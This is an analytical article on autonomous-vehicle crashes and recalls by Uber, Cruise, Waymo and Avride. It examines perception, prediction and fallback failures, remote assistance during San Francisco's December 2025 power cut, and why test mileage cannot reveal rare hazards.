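Suppose the bus brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared while the software predicts that it will hold its speed. The predicted position is then 3 metres too far up the road for two seconds ahead and 12 metres too far for four seconds ahead. Each new forecast repeats the mistake, as in the example of the towed pickup.

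Cruise described this as a prediction error, and it may have been, but the software was also wrong about what the front section was doing at that moment, which is a matter of tracking. The logs would show whether the software's estimate of the front section's current speed was already too high. If it was, tracking failed first and prediction only passed the error on. Cruise did not publish this data and entered "not reported" in the field for the cause.

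The mistake in the bus collision was almost the opposite of the one in Tempe. Uber's software discarded an object's history too readily, while Cruise's kept using outdated information about something it could no longer see. A tracker needs some memory to avoid losing pedestrians who pass behind a parked van, but new measurements must override that memory when they contradict it. Fixing one of these faults by changing how long the software keeps old data can easily move it towards the other.

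Investigators can also use the date when the fault appeared. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. An investigator could run the previous release on the same log and, if it braked in time, look only at what had changed between the two releases. This is one of the quickest diagnostic tests, but it works only for faults that an update introduced.

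Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision and said the problem would not recur. That November, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, it filed a much more serious recall covering the collision detection software in 950 systems (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

### Waymo's utility pole: a bad score and a missing edge

Waymo's collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 looks at first like a planning fault, because the car had detected the pole and had no need to predict its movement. According to The Robot Report, the car was pulling over when it hit the pole at 8 mph, and yellow stripes along both sides of the alley marked the path for vehicles.

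Waymo's explanation is more complicated. The company told NHTSA that such a collision required four conditions at once:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low damage score;
- the pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover;
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

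Waymo has not explained how the damage score works, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm would come from hitting an object. A car needs such an estimate because braking hard for every plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it. Suppose the planner adds up penalties, with 5 for stopping short of the kerb and 100 times the damage score for hitting an object. If a pole has a score of 0.9, the penalty for hitting it is 90, so the car stops short. If perception gives the pole a score of 0.02, the penalty is only 2, so the car drives on.

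In this example the planner calculated correctly from its inputs. The faults were in the score, which came from perception, and in the map, which should have had a hard edge there. One could still criticize Waymo's planner for using a single number to decide whether a solid object counts as an obstacle, but the company didn't describe that as the defect.

The fourth condition helps explain how such a fault might escape notice. If a rubbish bin stood beside a pole, the car would avoid the bin and so miss the pole as well. Engineers reviewing that drive would see a car steering safely round a pole. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous systems, similarly speculates that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that only pulling over exposed the error. Waymo has not publicly explained how a low damage score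 for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road tests, a question the post also raises.

Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles, finishing on 6 June 2024. The crash required all four conditions, so either change should have been enough to prevent the same crash. Making both gives some protection if the map is wrong elsewhere or the perception software is wrong about another kind of pole.

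A recall from May 2026 comes closer to a pure planning fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes on faster roads, where the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting water it might be unable to cross. The car detects the hazard but responds too weakly. Perception may still be partly at fault, because a planner with accurate information about deep water would presumably stop the car.

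Errors in the map and errors in reading signs can be just as hard to separate. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception fault. But the roadworks were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could in principle have kept the cars away from the ramp even if they missed the signs.

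### Gates and chains: detected too late, or detected and ignored

Thin obstacles are difficult at the first stage. If a lidar's rows of laser pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, and a level chain 1 centimetre thick can hang between two of them. At 5 metres the rows are less than 2 centimetres apart and the chain is much easier to pick up, but the car has little room left to stop. Many pulses pass straight through a barred gate and return from whatever is behind it, so the data contain a gate and an open road in the same place. (These spacings are only illustrative. Cameras also help, and a sagging chain crosses several rows.)

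The tracker has to discard stray readings from rain and dust, so it may also discard the few scattered returns from the chain. If it does, the log will show no obstacle and the planner continuing along the road.

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions in May 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded". This wording doesn't identify which stage failed in each collision. The cars may have missed chains in some cases and detected but misjudged gates in others, and these failures would need different repairs.

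One crash after the recall illustrates the second kind. In July 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park entrance, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph, according to the copy of the company's filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*. The car had presumably detected the arm, since it stopped for it. Investigators would need the logs to tell whether it then lost track of the arm, predicted that the arm would rise or treated it as something it could push past.

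Waymo wrote that its new software, installed across the fleet by 26 December 2024, had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, whereas Cruise had claimed that its fix ended the kind of collision it had with a bus. NHTSA closed its wider investigation of Waymo in July 2025, and The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited Waymo's recalls over collisions with poles and gates. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on a car complaints website, says NHTSA had by then counted 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury.

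These collisions may not count as edge cases, because gates are common and Waymo said its safety staff had identified the problem before NHTSA started asking about it.

### Avride: errors in ordinary driving

The 16 crashes that led NHTSA to investigate Avride, a smaller developer, had no unusual features. Its cars were driving in Dallas and Austin with a human supervisor in the driver's seat, and some carried passengers who had booked through Uber. NHTSA staff watched video of every crash, and the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes cars that changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, failed to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and struck stationary objects partly blocking it. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury.

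Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Avride's filing on a collision with an SUV. Avride's car was going straight along a street in clear weather, within its operational design domain.

NHTSA estimated that the fleet had 200 cars, which means one crash for every 12 or 13 cars. It wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". If a car repeatedly fails at changing lanes near other vehicles, the cause is a general weakness rather than a rare circumstance.

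The five questions still apply to each crash, but answering them separately for all sixteen could lead to sixteen small patches and a car that still changes lanes badly. Avride would learn more by measuring how often its cars leave too little room across all their lane changes, including those that ended harmlessly. It did some of this after NHTSA's inquiry, when it reviewed the crashes together with near misses and times when the supervisor took over.

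As a result, Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". That leaves open whether the cars failed to detect the neighbouring vehicle, mispredicted its movement or cut in regardless. The remedy is a clue, because it prevents lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. If the older software could identify such conflicts but changed lanes anyway, the fault was mainly in planning.

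Avride says that a series of updates had fixed the problem on all its cars by 27 April 2026, before NHTSA opened its investigation on 6 May. A further update, which warns the supervisor of a possible collision, had reached 60 per cent of the fleet by 8 August. But the recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, while NHTSA's list also includes cars that failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. Avride refers to 21 incidents and NHTSA to 16 crashes. NHTSA's list has 18 report numbers, but three appear to be versions of the same report, which gives 16.

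The distinction between an edge case and a lack of competence now matters to regulators. In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) complained of cars driving into emergency scenes and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. It wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and that a car that can't handle them has a "functional insufficiency". Developers have an obvious interest in calling a failure an edge case, because that makes it sound like bad luck. To justify the label, they should be able to name the rare condition without which the car would have coped. Cruise could name three such conditions for the bus crash. Avride has cited only "specific operating conditions", which is too vague to identify any.

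### When more than one thing failed

These crashes mostly can't be traced to a single failed stage. The Cruise collision fits that description reasonably well, if closely related stages such as tracking and prediction are counted together. The pole collision required both a bad score and an edge missing from the map. In Tempe, the labels, the discarded history, the assumed goals, the braking rules and the supervisor all contributed.

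The repair depends on how the faults combined. Waymo's pole collision happened only because several conditions coincided, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. In Uber's Tempe crash, each of the two faults may have been enough to spoil the forecast by itself, in which case Uber had to repair both. If Uber had changed the software only to keep the motion history, it could still have labelled the woman a bicycle and predicted that she would follow the lane, as it did 2.5 seconds before impact, when it had some history to work with. Programming it only to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere would have made no difference as long as it never labelled her a pedestrian.

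Engineers can tell these situations apart by running replays with one fault corrected at a time, then with the corrections together. Companies rarely publish such tests. The recall reports for the bus, the pole and the gates list the cause as "not reported", so the third column below combines the companies' accounts with inference.

| Case | Unusual feature | Failed stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
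| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | Classification and tracking, then prediction; braking rules worsened the result | Keep motion history; expect crossings anywhere; brake without delay; leave Volvo's emergency braking on |
| Cruise, bus, 2023 | Rear section of an articulated bus hid the front | Prediction, possibly tracking | Software update |
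| Waymo, pole, 2024 | Pole within the roadway during a pullover | Perception (damage score) and map | Software and map updates |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Thin barriers or barriers with gaps | Detection or response, not separated | Software updates, completed December 2024 |
| Waymo, flooding, 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Probably planning | Interim remedy on all affected cars |
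| Avride, 2025–2026 | None | Probably planning for lane changes; unclear for the other crashes | Limits on lane changes; collision warning for the supervisor |

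## How stopping, pulling over and asking for help can fail

When a robotaxi can't determine with confidence how to proceed, a part fails or the car has been in a collision, it slows down, stops in its lane or pulls over, and contacts remote assistance. If that doesn't solve the problem, it waits for staff to arrive. These fallback steps are meant to limit harm, but the car carries them out with the same sensors, map and software that may have caused the original problem.

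### What each step takes for granted

Cruise's cars graded their own faults from 1 to 5. An engineering review describes the scale and is attached to Cruise (2024), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi rides in the state. At level 1, a car could work until the end of the day. At level 2, it finished its trip under stricter limits and drove back to base. At level 3, it pulled over. At level 4, it had lost part of its main driving system, so a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. At level 5, it stopped quickly in its lane. A field team had to fetch any car at level 3 or above.

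A self-driving car attempts less as its abilities decline, which is sensible if it has assessed those abilities correctly. Each step also depends on the car's surroundings. Stopping in a lane is safe only if the traffic behind can see the car and get round it. To pull over, the car must detect where the road's edge is and whether anyone is in its way or underneath it. To get remote help, it must recognise that it needs help, and there must be a working data link and an available member of staff. Waiting for a field team is harmless only if the car isn't blocking anything important.

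After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the impact seemed.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a pedestrian under the car

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

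The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds for Cruise. Its published review is heavily redacted, but Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the review's timings with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's response.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk; Cruise car at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; car at 13.5 mph |
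| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; Cruise car at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; car at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering; car at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a degraded state |
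| 8.8 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with the logged speeds. The Cruise car travelled roughly 23 metres between the two impacts, and it could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at about 1.3 metres per second squared. By the time she landed in its lane, it had to brake at once, with no time to react. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane, based on a forecast that she would be gone in time.

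The fallback then made her injuries worse. The software used the last tracked position of the object it had hit to work out which side of the car had taken the impact. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the spot and drove on with the woman underneath.

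Cruise's engineers had designed the software to treat anything it hit other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to label her correctly did not affect this decision. But they had not protected the decision against an error about where she was.

A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software registered the difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. If it had not stopped for this reason, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

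Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had stood still for a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for the remote staff, and suspects that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly after earlier cars had blocked traffic. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had written about 50 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

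It took hours for the rest of the company to learn what the remote staff knew. The remote staff, who were contractors, described the crash as a "minor collision". Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise called the emergency services, which a bystander had alerted within two minutes. Cruise's engineers worked out at 3:45 am that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a full video, often over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

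In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every ten weeks at the higher rate and about every two years at the lower. The fault had been in the software since October 2021. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. In the filing, Cruise did not mention correcting the map or making cars wait for remote staff.

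### When staying put is the mistake

A rule never to move after hitting a person would have prevented the second injury to the woman in San Francisco, but such a rule can do harm. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo car that was still moving. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stopped on top of it. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 serious crashes. His foot wasn't broken. In both cases the safe response depended on where the person's body was relative to the wheels, but a robotaxi's sensors mostly point outwards.

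A stopped car can also endanger people without hitting them. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had begun testing on freeways but had not approved this car for them. The car stopped because it was outside its operational design domain. There was no shoulder, and it was left in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp.

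Four vehicles joined the freeway and got round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV came off the ramp, tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

A driver joining at 35 mph covers 30 metres in about two seconds, which is very little time to notice that a car ahead has stopped, check the next lane and move over, particularly in rain. The Waymo car had formally reached a minimal risk condition, but stopping there was probably more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit. The software could have chosen the exit only if Waymo had approved some driving outside the car's normal limits, solely to get back within them.

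Something similar seems to have happened in Miami in March 2026. A passenger wrote on Reddit that roadworks had led a Waymo car to the edge of its service area, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally, blocking a highway on-ramp. Several drivers had to swerve round it in the 45 minutes before a tow truck came. Waymo conceded that the event fell short of its standards.

### Remote assistance in practice

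Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo uses the term "fleet response" agents for the people who answer requests for help from its cars. Other teams talk to passengers, take calls from police and firefighters, coordinate the response to emergencies and collect stranded cars. The person who knows what has happened may therefore have no power to act on it, as with Cruise's contractors.

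Delay limits remote assistance. Even if a remote agent connects in just five seconds, a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time, so the agent is too late to prevent a crash.

Staffing also limits how much help cars can get. Employing one agent per car would save little compared with paying drivers, so each agent has to serve many cars. This works as long as requests are infrequent and don't all arrive at once.

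Agents also make mistakes. The NTSB has reported a case in which the data link and the request for help both worked, but a remote worker wrongly told the car that it could pass a stopped school bus. NHTSA was also examining Waymo's behaviour around school buses, but its inquiry, set out in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), concerns the driving system's performance. Even a well-repaired driving system can pass a bus illegally if it asks a person for help and follows a wrong answer.

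The companies reply that remote staff only advise, and that the car makes the final decision and can reject their advice. This protects against some errors, such as an agent suggesting a path through a parked van that the car can detect. It protects much less against a wrong answer about whether a school bus's red lights are flashing, because the car requests help when its own evidence is weak, and so has little basis for rejecting the answer. Since waiting needlessly behind a bus delays the car by only a minute, while passing it wrongly could kill a child, a company could require a second agent to confirm any permission to pass.

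### San Francisco's power cut: hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer before moving.

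In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had few problems at first. At about 5 pm, their requests for help rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

An example with assumed numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 800 cars each send one question every two hours, and ten agents take 30 seconds to answer each one. About seven questions arrive every minute and the agents can answer 20, so waits are short. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car sends a question every half hour. About 27 questions now arrive every minute, and the queue grows until 200 cars are stopped, waiting for answers. At that point the 600 cars still moving send 20 questions a minute, which is as many as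 the agents can answer. Each stopped car waits about ten minutes.

In reality the queue could grow further, because stopped cars cause traffic jams, which lead to more requests for help. This is a common-cause failure like the one in Phoenix, except that here one event triggered the shared rule in much of the fleet.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. It cautioned that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (The authority's summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to confuse stops with cars.)

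Other services that depended on Waymo's staff also slowed down. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Most of the city's reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars that couldn't get a response from staff couldn't return to base.

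The city acknowledged that its records can't separate the effects of Waymo's cars from those of the power cut. It logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many others because its staff were busy. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

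Axios pointed out in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the outage also hit mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog. Adding remote staff would shorten the backlog, but it would not help a car without a signal.

Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and makes them ask less often. In the example above, halving the number of questions would clear the queue without adding agents. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and with fewer of them, cars will cross more dark intersections without an agent's confirmation. The safety of this change depends on how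 often agents used to tell a car to wait when it was ready to go, and Waymo didn't include that number in its filing.

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026 and were not convinced that the changes went far enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo would free first responders to help people in a crisis. A company specialist answered that Waymo had helped train 1,000 first responders in the city, Futurism reports. Training helps firefighters move a stranded car faster, but it also makes them the last step in Waymo's fallback sequence. That summer, the mayor asked the state for tighter rules and Mahmood demanded an explanation for another traffic breakdown on 4 July, according to KQED.

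### Testing a fallback in the conditions that trigger it

Waymo said its confirmation rule had worked during smaller outages. In the example with ten agents, an outage that affected only 500 of the 800 cars would bring 19 questions a minute, just under the 20 that the agents can answer. Waits would stay fairly short and the system would appear sound, but at 27 questions a minute it fails. Success in small outages reveals very little about a service with a fixed capacity, so a company has to test it beyond that capacity, by replaying a day like 20 December with the whole fleet asking for help at once, or by running a drill with most of the agents absent. The test should measure how long cars stand still, where they stand and whether a dispatcher can still get through. The company should then repeat it with the mobile network down.

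A test of how a single car responds to a collision should put a dummy low against the bumper, where the lidar can hardly detect it, and give the car a wrong map, because those were the conditions in San Francisco. A frontal impact with a standing dummy would not have exposed the fault in Cruise's system. Koopman suggests that, to pass, the car should have established where every nearby pedestrian is, including under the car, before it moves again. To test stopping, engineers can force a simulated car to stop at thousands of points, including on roads just outside its operational design domain, and check where it ends up. This should quickly reveal problems such as a stop just past a freeway ramp with no shoulder.

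Some of these tests need the city's help. San Francisco has asked the CPUC to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans and test them with local agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet. In May 2026, at the request of CPUC staff, Waymo submitted written procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026). But staff may not follow written procedures during an emergency. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents in October 2023, but one person whom the law firm interviewed said that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive".

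## Why test miles do not reveal rare situations

When its cars hit the towed pickup in December 2023, Waymo had driven between about 7 and 10 million miles without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, counted 7.14 million miles through the end of that October, and Waymo (2024) reported over 10 million the following February. This was roughly ten human lifetimes of driving, based on Waymo's (2026) figure of 200 lifetimes for 170 million miles. Even that much driving might not include a situation that occurs, on average, once in 10 million miles.

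### The chance of never having met it

Suppose a situation turns up at random, at a small average rate of r per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without meeting it is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through m miles is (1 − r)^m. For small r this is almost exactly

P(not met) = e^(−rm),

where e is about 2.718 and rm is the average number of times a fleet would meet the situation in that distance. For a situation that turns up once in 10 million miles, rm is 1 after 10 million miles, and the chance of not having met it is 37 per cent. If many fleets each drove that far, more than a third would never come across it.

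Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives the chance that a situation is still unmet at each stage.

| How often it turns up | After 7.14 million miles | After 10 million miles | After 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | 49% | 37% | Practically zero |
| Once in 100 million miles | 93% | 90% | 7% |
| Once in a billion miles | 99% | 99% | 76% |

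To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a situation at least once, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between occurrences, because the chance of missing it over that distance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. For a situation that occurs once every billion miles on average, that means about 3 billion miles. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so at that pace it would need almost 14 more years to reach 3 billion.

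Even when a car meets a rare situation once, the company may learn nothing from it, because the car can get through by luck. For example, a car might miss a utility pole only because it is steering round a bin.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The same formula can turn a clean record into a limit on the risk. If a fleet drives m miles without a fatal crash, one can ask how high the true rate could be before such a record became implausible. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many failure-free miles n would be enough:

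n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test and that every mile carries the same risk, which implies that neither the roads nor the software changes. The benchmark covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles and lorries. Kalra and Paddock treat it as exactly known, although the American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.12 in 2015, according to RAND's figure for the later year. The confidence level matters more. At 50 per cent, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the required distance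 drops to about 64 million miles.

A test needs the fewest miles if the cars have no fatal crashes. If they do have fatal crashes, but 20 per cent fewer than human drivers, the test needs 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the equivalent test for reported injuries needs only 161 million miles.

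Waymo's latest total is very close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't satisfy the calculation's assumptions, because the company has changed its software and the roads it drives on many times. It also drove those miles after deciding that its cars were ready for the public. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, compared this with aviation, where regulators can see afterwards that most airliners had few accidents but have to decide in advance whether a new type will have few.

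It takes fewer miles to detect a large difference in crash rates. By Waymo's count, its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. This is good evidence about the average risk so far, but much weaker evidence about which rare situations the cars would still mishandle.

### A thousand kinds of surprise

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard that a car can't handle, and a fleet meets each kind once every billion miles on average. The fleet will then meet one of these hazards about once every million miles.

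After 200 million miles, the chance that the fleet has met any particular kind of surprise is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1 per cent. The fleet has had about 200 surprises, but some were repeats, so only about 181 kinds have appeared. If the company repairs every one of them perfectly, about 819 kinds remain, and the rate of surprises falls by only 18 per cent, to one every 1.2 million miles. Halving the original rate would take 693 million miles, and cutting it by 90 per cent would take 2.3 billion.

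In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cases, one with 100 kinds of surprise and one with 100,000. In both, surprises initially occur once every million miles. The table also includes the example above, and assumes that the company fixes every kind of surprise its fleet meets in a billion miles.

| Kinds of surprise | Average distance between meetings with each kind | Share of kinds met | Distance between surprises after repairs |
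|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | Over 99.99% | 22 billion miles |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 63% | 2.7 million miles |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 1% | 1.01 million miles |

After a billion miles, the company has almost certainly found every kind of surprise if there are 100 kinds, but if there are 100,000, the miles and about a thousand repairs have made almost no difference. The company could not have worked out which case it was in from the initial rate of surprises.

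Koopman argues that real roads may resemble the last row. He calls this a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of very rare event that together they make up a large share of the total risk. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that, if so, simply driving, failing and fixing over and over might never make a car acceptably safe. He was tentative at the time, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides, but he now treats the heavy tail as the expected case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he estimates that catching enough edge cases to tolerate the rest is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

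Early progress can be misleading because some hazards are less rare than others. If the fleet faces the 1,000 rare kinds plus ten that each turn up once in 10 million miles, it starts with two surprises every million miles. In the first 200 million miles, it meets all ten of the more common kinds and 181 of the rare ones, and repairs cut the rate of surprises by 59 per cent. In the next 200 million miles, the same effort cuts the remaining rate by only 18 per cent. A manager who expected the initial rate of improvement to continue would badly underestimate the remaining work.

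### Why ordinary features make so many kinds

An edge case can involve only familiar objects, which makes it more plausible that a road could hold 100,000 different surprises. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car could have trained on thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without learning to distinguish these two situations.

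The number of combinations like this grows quickly as features are added. If 100 ordinary features, such as rain, a tow truck or a shared turn lane, each appear independently in one mile out of 100, any particular pair occurs together once in 10,000 miles, any three once in a million, and any four once in 100 million. There are about 3.9 million possible sets of four, so a car meets one of them every 25 miles on average.

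Almost all of these combinations are harmless. But if only one in 100,000 confused the software, there would still be 39 dangerous ones, and a fleet would meet one of the 39 about every 2.6 million miles. Any particular one would be so rare that, as of June 2026, Waymo's whole fleet would still have had a 7 per cent chance of never having met it.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar calculation for the car's own subsystems. If any six of 100 subsystems can interact to cause a fault, it counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a fault could occur. This figure is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in every possible order and allows a subsystem to interact with itself. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, still far more than anyone could test one by one.

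Real features aren't independent. Rain brings umbrellas and roadworks bring cones, so some combinations are much more common than calculated and others never happen. The larger weakness is that the calculation treats every combination as a separate problem, when a driver who knows how to pass a tow truck and how to drive in rain can usually pass a tow truck in the rain.

### When one repair covers many kinds

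The main reply to Koopman is that a good repair, or a well-learned skill, also works in situations nobody has met yet. Suppose the 1,000 kinds of hazard fall into 100 families of ten, and repairing any member of a family repairs the other nine. The fleet meets each family once every 100 million miles on average, so after 200 million miles it has met 86 per cent of them (1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86). Repairs then cut the rate of surprises by 86 per cent, to one every 7.4 million miles, compared with a cut of 18 per cent if each repair fixes only one kind of hazard.

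If each repair covers g kinds of surprise, the share of surprises left after 200 million miles is e^(−0.2g), so doubling g has the same effect as doubling the distance.

Some hazards may not belong to a family. If half of the 1,000 kinds belong to families of ten and the other half each need their own repair, the rate falls by 52 per cent. Most of the remaining surprises come from the kinds outside any family, so later repairs achieve less.

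Koopman agreed in 2018 that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations would help, and he disagrees with optimists mainly about how much. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) make the optimistic case, noting that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. They suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could bring similar general knowledge to driving, although such models still hallucinate.

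Skills learned from ordinary driving may not carry over well to roadworks. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into simulations of 2,201 work zones and used them to test five planners developed on ordinary driving. They gave the planners the true positions of all objects, so missed cones couldn't explain a failure. They kept only scenes in which the human driver's recorded route scored above 90 on the simulator's scale. The three learned planners scored between 18 and 33. A planner built on written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 58.

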